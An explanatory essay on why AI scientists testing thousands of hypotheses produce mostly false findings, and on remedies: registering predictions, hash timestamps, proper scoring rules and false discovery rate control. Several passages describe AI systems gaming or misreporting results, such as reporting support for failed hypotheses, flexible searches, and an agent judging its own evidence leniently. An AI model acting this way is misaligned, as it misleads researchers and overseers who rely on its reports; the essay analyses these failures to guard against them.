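Suppose an AI scientist tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. It runs one planned test of each, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 pass. Of the 9,900 false ones, 495 (5%) pass by chance. Only 80 of the 575 positive findings, about 14%, are true, even though the system ran every test correctly.

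Now suppose the system has a false-positive rate of 60%, which is close to the combined rate that Simmons and colleagues found and lies between the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet on simulated data. Then 5,940 false hypotheses pass, and only 1.3% of the positive findings are true. Each hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true before the test, so passing the test barely changes the chance that it is true. A flexible search would also find more of the true effects, but even if it found all 100, the share of positive findings that are true would rise only to 1.7%.

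The result depends heavily on the quality of the hypotheses. The table gives the outcome for 10,000 hypotheses with 80% power.

| Hypotheses that are true | True positives | False positives at a 5% rate | Share of positives that are true | False positives at a 60% rate | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 5,940 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 5,400 | 13% |
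| 25% | 2,000 | 375 | 84% | 4,500 | 31% |

With planned tests, most positive findings are true if at least 6% of the hypotheses tested are true. With a false-positive rate of 60%, at least 43% of the hypotheses would have to be true.

Nobody knows what share of AI-generated hypotheses are true, and it must vary widely between fields. If the 936 agents had run one planned test per study with 80% power, their 22.6% success rate would imply that about 23% of their main hypotheses were true. But they could explore their questions with little effort before settling on a hypothesis. If an AI scientist checked every approved drug for an effect on dementia, the share of true hypotheses would probably be 1% at most.

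A system could raise the share by discarding weak ideas before testing them, but current models are poor at this. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate hypotheses that scientists had also rated. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good score, and their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability of being true never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did better, although scientists can also be wrong about which hypotheses are true.

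When an AI system tests thousands of hypotheses, ignoring even a small share of failed tests can produce more false findings than chance does. Suppose the system runs only planned tests, but reports support for one in ten of the hypotheses that fail them. If 1% of the 10,000 hypotheses are true, 9,405 false ones fail, so this adds about 940 false findings to the 495 that passed by chance. It adds only two true findings, because nearly all the failed hypotheses are false. The share of positive findings that are true falls from 14% to about 5%.

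False findings can also appear to confirm one another. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) gives the example of an AI scientist that proposes ways to improve self-control. It might retrieve the many early papers on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited reserve, but miss the later failures to replicate them. A second system could then cite its proposal as evidence, and a third could cite both. Readers would see three sources that agree, though all three rest on the same omission. This can happen even if no agent copies another's cheating, and systems built on the same model are especially likely to share a mistake.

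The number of positive findings matters as well as the share that are true, because someone has to test them again on new data to remove most of the false ones. A laboratory that could check 100 findings a year would need almost six years to check the 575 from planned tests and 60 years to check the 6,020 from a flexible search. If its own tests had 80% power, it would confirm about 11 true findings in its first year of checking the planned tests, but only about one in its first year of checking the flexible search.

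## What would AI-generated hypotheses have to register?

A reader who sees 6,020 positive findings from an AI scientist can't tell how many hypotheses it tested, or which ones it formed after seeing the results. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository that would make this information public. The program running an experiment would file each hypothesis there before the test, in a structured form that other programs could search and check.

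### Why keep the failures?

The repository is mainly meant to limit p-hacking, but Bisht and colleagues also want to use it to train better AI scientists. It would automatically collect the failures missing from the published literature.

Two studies of chemical reactions suggest how useful records of failed reactions might be. In 2022 Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues skewed a set of training data towards successes as heavily as the published literature is skewed, and the correlation between a model's predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. In 2025 Toniato and colleagues started with a model that was right about 52.9% of reactions of a certain type. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this only to 54.9%, but a method that also used 748 failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes worked better than the method that also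 used failures.

Failures therefore seem most useful where successes are rare. But Toniato and colleagues used computer-generated failures. A model would probably learn little from an entry that recorded only a hypothesis and the word "failed", so entries meant for training would also need the test conditions and the result.

Developers could also use the repository to train AI scientists to propose less familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of recent papers and asked for new hypotheses. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, by a standard measure of diversity. Using one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. In biology, the same change raised it from 2.6 to 3.1.

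### What if an experiment costs a dollar?

Vaccaro offers a more detailed template, designed for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. Researchers would record the exact model version, its settings and the full wording of every prompt. They would also state how they will handle refusals and malformed answers, which analyses test hypotheses and which are exploratory, and how much pilot testing they did. Testing 15 prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but researchers should disclose it, because they may have chosen the prompt that gave the result they expected.

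Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive, but that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. For a similar reason, medical researchers already register reviews of published studies, even though reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing.

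The objection has some force, because a sceptic can rerun a one-dollar experiment. But rerunning the published version doesn't reveal the versions the researcher discarded. Running all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, at a dollar and 30 seconds each, would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. A determined critic might do that for one paper, but not for every paper.

The objection is much weaker against forward predictions. An AI scientist can search old hospital records at almost no cost, but it can't see the dementia diagnoses of 2030 in advance. Forward predictions also fix a weakness in Vaccaro's template, which asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that this confirmation doesn't guarantee honesty, but outsiders don't need it when the data don't exist yet.

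### Records kept during the work

An AI system can influence a project before anyone has a hypothesis to register. Trattner points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026) that journals ask researchers to disclose their use of AI, but not which choices it influenced. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. Such a record could show, for example, that an AI system suggested studying dementia rather than strokes. A registered prediction about dementia wouldn't show this, because it would be written after the topic was chosen.

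In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a record of this kind into an agent's software. Each hypothesis gets an entry with a testable prediction, the earlier hypotheses it came from, and the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if that probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to give a reason for shelving it.

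Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the system on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour. It produced 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and resolved all of them. In one set of runs, an ordinary planning agent with the same language model spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief.

The weakness is that the agent judges its own evidence and chooses its own probabilities. Every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough, and they suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

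### A registration, field by field

The table shows what an AI scientist might file in December 2026 for the dementia hypothesis. The numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The blood-pressure drug delays dementia in people over 65 |
| Measured quantity | The rate of new dementia diagnoses among patients who start the drug in 2027, divided by the rate among similar patients who start a named alternative, as calculated by the attached code |
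| Direction and size | A ratio between 0.70 and 0.90, meaning 10% to 30% fewer diagnoses |
| Probability | 33% |
| Data source and date | Records of a named hospital network up to 31 December 2030, copied on 1 July 2031 |
| Exclusions | Anyone with an earlier dementia diagnosis or an earlier prescription for either drug; patients who switch drugs stay in their original group |
| What counts as failure | Any ratio outside the range; with fewer than 500 diagnoses in either group, the prediction counts as untested |
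| Model version | Exact name and version of the language model, its settings, prompts and tools, and the date its training data end |
| Sibling hypotheses | 400 generated in the same search, 20 registered, with links to all 20 |

The claim and the measured quantity need separate fields because the prediction can come true even when the claim is false, for example if doctors give the drug mainly to healthier patients. The AI scientist could check for this by registering a second prediction about something the drug shouldn't affect, such as hospital admissions for flu. If flu admissions also fell by 10% to 30%, the patients' better general health would be the more likely explanation.

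The size of the effect determines how much data the test needs. With 100 diagnoses in each group, a drug with no effect would still have about a 22% chance of giving a ratio between 0.70 and 0.90. With 500 in each group, that chance falls to about 5%, while a drug that prevents 20% of diagnoses would give a ratio in that range about 95% of the time. If 6% of patients receive a diagnosis by the end of 2030, each group needs more than 8,000 patients to reach 500 diagnoses. A single hospital would probably be too small, so the table names a network.

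The probability refers to the prediction, not to the claim. Suppose the AI scientist thinks the claim has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, the ratio has a 75% chance of falling in the range, since the effect could be smaller than 10% or larger than 30%. If it is false, the chance is 5%. The probability that the prediction succeeds is then 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%. The agent in Takahara and Mizoguchi's system records the probability of the claim, which is harder to score because nobody directly observes whether the claim is true.

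The data source should make the answer indisputable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a set of questions about future science written to meet this standard. Each is about a measurable event whose outcome an authoritative source can settle.

The date the data are copied also matters, because databases change. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) registered lists of 20 medical topics that a company's software predicts will grow quickly. Gracia will check them in 2029 and 2030 against PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Between August and October 2026, updates replaced about 1.3 million of PubMed's 40 million records. Running the same program on the updated data gave the same 20 topics for one list but ranked eight of them differently. Hospitals also add and correct diagnoses late, so the dementia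 registration allows six months before the data are copied.

Exclusion rules stop anyone from removing inconvenient cases later. In tests of AI systems, those cases include runs that crash. If an agent solves 60 of 100 problems and researchers exclude 20 of its 40 failures as technical errors, its success rate appears to be 75%. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests whether agents revise their beliefs, avoids this by keeping records of every attempted run.

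Failure is easy to define for the dementia prediction, since a ratio of 0.95 or 0.60 would be wrong. Projects with several results need a rule for mixed ones. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer systems, specified in advance that the project would continue if two of three results were significant, release a limited version if the results were mixed, and change direction if there was no effect. The dementia registration also needs the "untested" category, so that a prediction with too little data stays on the record without counting as a success or a failure.

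Registering the model version lets readers check what the model could have learned in training and judge its record over many predictions. A general name is not enough, because companies can change the model behind it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes an experiment that used five models under such names. The companies' systems returned only those names, so the researchers could not establish whether these were the models they had tested before. If the test is of the model itself, researchers can also register a rule for choosing a model that doesn't yet exist, as Thomas and colleagues did.

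Sibling hypotheses are the others the AI scientist produced in the same search. The registration should distinguish those it registered from those it only generated. The 380 it didn't register can't produce a lucky success, because nobody will test them on the new data. But they show that the AI scientist considered many possibilities, which may make its choice less impressive. Since AI-generated hypotheses often resemble one another, readers would learn more from links to their text than from the count alone.

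### How a hash dates a secret prediction

An operator may want to prove when it made a prediction without revealing the prediction to competitors. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning text of any length into a short code called a digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government standard, specifies the widely used SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing the text will almost certainly change the digest, and there is no practical way to recover the text from its digest or to find two texts with the same digest.

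The operator publishes the digest in 2026 and keeps the registration private. In 2031 the operator reveals the registration, and anyone can calculate its digest and compare it with the published one. If the digests match, the registration must have existed in 2026.

Short or standardised predictions need a salt, which is a long random number that the operator adds to the text before calculating the digest. Otherwise, someone who knew the form of the dementia registration could fill in each approved drug and each plausible range, calculate all the digests and look for a match. Gracia added a salt to each entry in the two most recent lists. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a forecasting contest that uses the same method to keep AI agents from copying one another. Each agent submits a digest before the deadline and reveals its forecasts and salt afterwards.

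The digest also needs a reliable date, to prove that the prediction is at least that old. Photographing a hostage with the day's newspaper, a comparison used in Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024), proves the reverse, that the picture is no older than the paper. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that proving a document existed by a certain date requires an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. Printing the digest in a newspaper would work, because nobody can later change every copy. The company Surety has done this since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of its digests in the *New York Times*.

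A newspaper could print one digest to cover all AI-generated hypotheses, since it could not print one for each. Bayer and colleagues describe how to combine digests in pairs and repeat the process with the results until only one remains. An operator can prove that a prediction was included by keeping one digest from each round, which comes to 20 digests for a million predictions. OpenTimestamps, a free service that the developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, combines digests in this way and puts the final one in the public record of Bitcoin transactions. Todd estimates that the dates are very likely accurate to within two or three hours.

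An error of a few hours would not matter for the dementia prediction, but AI experiments can finish in less time than that. One experiment in *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper about a model that writes database queries, produced its first result seven minutes after registration. The researchers kept the registrations in their own files, and they added some of them at the same time as the results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, but for three steps the public timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. Readers have to rely on the researchers' own logs for the order of those steps. An automated pipeline could avoid the problem by waiting for the timestamp before starting the test.

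A timestamp dates a prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that it is the only one its author made. Todd points out that someone can timestamp two contradictory texts and later reveal whichever is convenient. A timestamp on the prediction also doesn't date the data. An operator who already had results from an automated laboratory could write a matching "prediction", timestamp it, and then copy the results into a new file. This is much harder if the data come from thousands of patients who start treatment after the timestamp, under the care of people the operator doesn't control.

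### Should the registration be public?

A public registration lets outsiders object to a vague outcome or a poor comparison while the operator can still change it. It also makes failures hard to hide. A sealed registration protects a commercially valuable idea and can keep the prediction from influencing the result. If doctors read in 2027 that the drug was expected to delay dementia, they might prescribe it to different patients or interpret early symptoms differently.

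A drawback of sealing is that outsiders can't examine the choices in Gracia's lists until the results are due. Gracia has published the rule for judging the lists, but not the lists themselves or the full design of the software. The author works for the company concerned, which makes outside scrutiny more important. Gracia has promised to publish the result even if the lists do no better than chance.

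Giving the full text to an independent registry would be safer than relying on such promises. The registry would publish the text on a fixed date, whether or not the prediction had succeeded. It could also show from the start how many sealed predictions each operator had filed. Bayer and colleagues describe a way to link each digest to the one before it, so that nobody can later remove or insert an entry without detection. For the dementia prediction, the registry could publish the text in January 2031, after the last diagnosis that counts.

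### Who runs the test, and which hypotheses does the rule cover?

The operator of an AI scientist has an interest in its success, so someone else should run the test where possible. In the dementia example, the hospital network could run the registered code on its own records and send the answer to the registry. Independent testing is harder when an AI scientist works in its own laboratory. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes logs of an agent's actions that neither the agent nor its operator could alter without detection. Such a log would show what the agent did and what data it received, though the data could still have come from a faulty instrument.

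The people who judge the result should also be independent. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, one AI model wrote the questions, classified the errors and judged the answers. The researchers had planned for a lawyer to review part of the work but used two other AI systems instead. They disclosed the change and called the lack of human review the study's main limitation. The dementia prediction leaves less to interpretation because the code produces a single ratio.

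Bisht and colleagues' rule would cover every hypothesis that an AI scientist tests. That seems right for brief entries, which a program can file in almost no time. A full forward prediction for every hypothesis would be impractical. In one run, Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent produced 16 hypotheses about a single question, many of them steps towards a later one. If each had to wait for new data, the agent could hardly work.

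A more workable rule would require a brief entry before each test, and a forward prediction only for hypotheses that the operator wants to present as findings. Papers could still include the others, labelled as exploratory, as Vaccaro recommends. Laboratory software could block any test that lacks an entry number, but this would miss a researcher who asked a chatbot for ten ideas, chose one and tested it by hand. To cover that case, journals would have to ask researchers where the hypothesis came from, and researchers could use Trattner's decision record to answer.

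## How should the predictions be scored and counted?

Registered predictions should help readers decide which findings to believe and which AI scientists to trust. A successful prediction is a poor guide to either unless readers also know how likely it was to come true by chance and how many other predictions the operator registered.

### What one forward test achieves

In the earlier example, an AI scientist ran planned tests of 10,000 hypotheses and reported 575 positive findings, of which only 80 were true. Its operator now registers a forward prediction for each finding, and someone tests each prediction once on new data. If a true finding has an 80% chance of passing and a false one has a 5% chance, about 64 true findings and 25 false ones pass. The share of findings that are true rises from 14% among those reported to 72% among those that pass.

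A flexible search leaves many more false findings to remove, so one test is not enough.

| | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tests, before any forward test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After one forward test | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Flexible search, before any forward test | 80 | 5,940 | 1.3% |
| After one forward test | 64 | 297 | 18% |
| After a second forward test | 51 | 15 | 78% |

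Each test a finding passes multiplies its odds of being true by 16, because true findings are 16 times as likely to pass as false ones. Ioannidis (2005) used similar arithmetic in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* to reach the conclusion in the title. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) agreed but showed that a few successful replications can greatly increase the chance that a finding is true. They warn that this works only if researchers report every replication and make each one large enough. With 20% power instead of 80%, only 16 of the 80 true findings would pass, along with the 25 false ones, so 39% of the findings that passed would be true.

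The calculation also assumes that false findings pass only by luck, but a biased comparison can pass every time. Suppose 50 of the 495 false findings came from biases also present in the new data, such as doctors giving a drug mainly to healthier patients. If all 50 passed again, only 47% of the surviving findings would be true.

The dementia prediction had a 75% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Success would therefore raise the AI scientist's 40% confidence in the drug to 91%, and failure would lower it to 15%. Failure would not rule the drug out, because its effect might be real but smaller than the registered range.

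### Scoring a stated probability

Counting successes ignores how confident the AI scientist was. The dementia prediction was registered with a 33% chance of success, and a scoring rule can combine that probability with the outcome in a single number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems led weather forecasters to state something other than what they believed. To fix this, Brier squared the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the version now used for yes-or-no questions, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. The dementia prediction would score 0.45 if it succeeded and 0.11 if it failed.

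The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose the penalty were simply the difference between the probability and the outcome. An AI scientist that believed 33% would expect a penalty of 0.44 if it stated 33%, but only 0.33 if it stated 0%, so it would do better to exaggerate. With squared differences, it expects 0.22 for stating 33%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.33 for 0%. In general, for someone who believes the probability is q and states p:

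expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when p equals q. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is again perfect and worse forecasts have more negative scores. It penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. If a prediction fails, raising its stated probability from 90% to 99% would have worsened the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubled the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

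*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that capping that penalty makes the rule improper. Suppose no penalty can exceed the one for giving a 1-in-1,000 chance to an event that then happens. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 can then expect a slightly better score by calling the event impossible.

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently when there are more than two outcomes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave a win, draw and loss probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gave the win a higher probability but gets a slightly worse Brier score. This can't happen with yes-or-no predictions. For those, the Brier score is probably the better default because a single mistake can't ruin a long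 record.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay's university department runs forecasting tournaments for the World Cup. If only the winner got a prize, someone in second place near the end might state 100% for a result they thought had a 55% chance, because they would need a lucky gamble to win. A journal that accepted findings only from AI scientists above some cut-off score would create the same incentive to gamble.

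### Skill against a baseline

A forecaster can score well because the questions are easy. If 90% of the events in a set happen, giving every event a 90% chance produces an average Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Now suppose half the events in another set happen, and a forecaster correctly sorts them into those with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance. The average score is 0.16, which looks worse, although this forecaster can tell which events are more likely.

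The usual remedy is to compare the score with that of a baseline forecast. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a paper about weather, uses a common formula:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

If the baseline forecast is always the rate at which such events happen, the first forecaster has a skill of 0. The second has a skill of 0.36, since the baseline scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time. A negative skill means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

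*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows why scores should be compared with the base rate. It tested six language models, without search, on resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. Their skill was therefore only about 0.11 to 0.15, even though the training data of three of them ran past that date and may have contained some of the answers. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% but worse than the base rate. Newer models that can search may well do better, but they would need the same comparison.

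Forecasting skill includes knowing which predictions to doubt. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the results of only about 20% of scientific experiments, but their accuracy was about 80% on the experiments they considered most predictable and only 5% on those they considered least predictable. The AI models in the study could not tell which of their own predictions were more reliable. A laboratory could still use the experts' predictions by acting only on those the experts trusted.

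Choosing a baseline for scientific predictions is harder than calculating the score. *Foresight Arena* uses the market price just before the deadline as its baseline, so an agent that copies the market scores zero. Few hypotheses about drugs or crystals have a market, but a registry could instead use the success rate of similar past predictions, a simple statistical model, or estimates from experts who haven't seen the AI system's hypothesis.

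Suppose such experts give the dementia prediction a 15% chance, against the AI scientist's 33%. The AI scientist's score will be better than theirs by 0.27 if the prediction succeeds and worse by 0.09 if it fails. On average, it gains 0.03 if its probability is right and loses 0.03 if theirs is. The registry should record the baseline with the prediction, because people who know the result will find it hard to remember how surprising it was. MacKay adds that scores from different sets of questions can't be compared fairly, so a ranking of AI scientists in different fields would mean little.

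### How many predictions make a track record?

Suppose outsiders would give each of an AI scientist's predictions an even chance, and 12 of its first 20 come true. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 25% of the time. If the AI scientist's true success rate is 60%, a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold needs about 150 predictions to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 50%. The test would need about 37 predictions if the true rate were 70%, and more than 600 if it were 55%.

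Riskier predictions reduce the number needed. If outsiders would give each prediction a 15% chance and the AI scientist is right 33% of the time, 30 to 40 predictions are enough to tell the two rates apart. This is another reason to prefer narrow predictions that outsiders expect to fail.

Small differences between good forecasters take many more predictions to detect. *Foresight Arena* calculates that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market takes 348 predictions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392, if the agent's probabilities typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities of evenly balanced events with one whose probabilities are all off by 10 percentage points. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the department's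 2010 tournament by 0.002 and concludes that this was probably luck.

An AI scientist could register 150 predictions in a day, but the results might take years. When the dementia prediction comes due in 2031, the operator will almost certainly be using a different model. Quick laboratory tests would produce a track record sooner, but it might not show how well the AI predicts slower medical results. In Li and colleagues' study, the gap between one model's best and worst subjects was several times larger than any difference between the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, although only 34 of the questions were on geopolitics.

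### Why the registered total matters

The registered total is the number of predictions registered, including those that failed or were never tested. Suppose an operator announces 12 successful predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck. If the operator registered 20 predictions, 12 successes would be overwhelming evidence that the operator can find real effects, but if the total was 240, we would expect 12 successes even if every hypothesis were false.

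In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that researchers should report how many attempts they made along with the strength of the evidence. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one lucky success is more likely than not after 14 attempts.

Readers also need the total number of predictions to estimate how many successes are real, even without knowing which ones. Suppose a registry contains 575 predictions, of which 89 succeeded, and the tests had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If every hypothesis were false, about 29 predictions would have succeeded. Each hypothesis that is true rather than false adds 0.75 successes on average (0.80 minus 0.05), so the other 60 successes suggest that about 80 hypotheses were true. About 64 of those should have succeeded, so roughly 72% of the 89 successes are real.

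Readers sometimes need the total for the whole registry, not just for one operator, because Barnes's point about large communities of forecasters also applies to companies. If 100 companies each register one false hypothesis, about five will succeed by luck, and a reader may hear about those five only because they succeeded.

### Limiting false discoveries in a fixed batch

Someone who wants to act on individual successes may find it unacceptable that 28% of them are false. The false discovery rate is the average share of accepted findings that are false, and statisticians have methods for keeping it below a chosen limit.

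Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the best-known method in 1995. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the chosen limit. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, then accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values. The table applies the method to ten invented predictions with a limit of 5%.

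| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Meets its threshold? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | Above 0.20 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

The method accepts four findings, including the third, because the fourth meets its threshold. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept six. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests would accept only two, because that correction is designed to avoid even one false positive in the whole batch. Benjamini and Hochberg's method allows a few false positives as long as there are many more true ones.

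The registered total is essential here too. If the operator hid the four worst results, the thresholds would rise, and the method would accept all six remaining findings.

The registered code should also calculate an exact p-value, such as the chance that a drug with no effect would give a ratio of diagnoses this low, rather than only a yes or no. A success that had a 5% chance of happening by luck has, in effect, a p-value of 0.05. A batch of such successes could meet a 5% limit only if every prediction in the batch succeeded. For the 575 findings, a threshold of about 0.007 would accept only three or four false ones, and about 95% of the accepted findings would be true. Keeping 80% power at that threshold would require roughly 60% to 80% more data.

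### Limiting them in an endless stream

Benjamini and Hochberg's method needs every p-value before it can accept any finding, but an AI scientist may never stop producing hypotheses. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out that rerunning a batch method as new results arrive can overturn earlier decisions. For example, a hospital could change its prescriptions because of an accepted finding, only for unrelated tests to reverse that acceptance.

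In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, each decision is final. The researcher starts with a small error budget and uses some of it on each test, and each discovery restores some. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) sets out a version in which an unsuccessful test at a threshold of 0.01 reduces the budget by just over 0.01, and a discovery adds a fixed amount. Discoveries can add to the budget because the limit applies to the share of findings that are false, so a longer list of findings can include more false ones.

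In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) built LORD, a successor to alpha-investing, into software for AI scientists. In an illustrative run, the first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009 and is tested against a threshold of 0.00027. It passes, which raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at the usual 0.05 threshold but fails here, and the next threshold falls to 0.00057.

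Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false. With LORD only 1.1% were false, which was stricter than the 5% limit required, but power fell from 64% to 29%, so it found about 58 of the 200 real effects instead of 128. A newer method, SAFFRON, is designed to waste less of the budget by using the number of large p-values so far to estimate how many of the hypotheses were false. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) used SAFFRON in an automated system that proposes and tests hypotheses.

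These methods could also work for a registry that many operators share. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) considers a public database that many research groups use and that sets the threshold for each new test. If operators share one budget, an operator who registers many bad hypotheses makes the tests stricter for everyone else. Separate budgets would avoid this but would not limit the false discovery rate across the whole registry.

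Error-control procedures such as LORD cannot correct invalid p-values. When Sargsyan's software used a common but unsuitable test to compare five changes to a wine-classifying program, three passed LORD's thresholds, but none did with a valid test. In a separate check where there was no real difference, the unsuitable test gave a significant result 37% of the time instead of 5%.

### Evidence as a bet

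Most of these methods use p-values, but newer ones use e-values. An e-value is easiest to understand as the amount a fair bet returns per dollar staked. Suppose a sceptic thinks the dementia prediction has a 5% chance of success. At fair odds, a $1 bet would return $20 if the prediction succeeds and nothing if it fails, which averages $1 if the sceptic is right. If the hypothesis is false, the average e-value can't exceed 1, so the chance of an e-value of 20 or more can't exceed 5%.

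The bettor can stake the winnings on another test of the same hypothesis. Two successes in a row would turn $1 into $400, and the bettor can stop at any time without invalidating the calculation. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) uses this property in POPPER, a system in which AI agents test the implications of a hypothesis one after another and decide when they have enough evidence. A registry could combine a hypothesis's successes and failures over several years in the same way. A cautious bettor would stake only part of the money each time, so that one failure wouldn't erase all the earlier evidence.

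E-values are also useful when tests are related. According to *e-GAI* (2025), alpha-investing methods based on p-values guarantee their limit only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which is rarely true in practice. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes an e-value version of Benjamini and Hochberg's method that works however the tests are related. The e-LOND method offers the same guarantee for streams of tests, but it misses many real effects, according to *e-GAI*.

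### Predictions that succeed or fail together

Predictions from AI scientists are likely to be related. Bisht and colleagues found that different models propose similar hypotheses, and models also tend to make the same mistakes. Predictions can share data too. If the hospital network in the dementia example changed how it diagnosed the disease, the change could affect every prediction that relied on those diagnoses.

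The effective number of independent predictions depends on the total, N, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to groups of AI forecasters. Ten copies of one small model had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies hardly raised that number, but mixing two families of models raised it to about 2.3. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the models' errors unusually similar.

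*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. But it measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and each question's outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters that always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, so the figures probably exaggerate how much the models' reasoning has in common.

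Even a weak correlation between results can greatly reduce the evidence a track record provides. If the results of 150 predictions have an average correlation of 0.05, they provide about as much evidence as 18 independent predictions. If the 150 are instead spread across 30 unrelated data sources, with five predictions from each and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much as 50 independent ones. A registry should therefore record which predictions share a model, a search or a data source, and treat each group as a unit when it calculates how much of a record could be luck.

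Correlation doesn't change the average number of lucky successes, but it makes them cluster. We would still expect about 25 of 495 false findings to pass, but almost none might pass in some years and hundreds might in others. Many successes in one year from a single AI scientist are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

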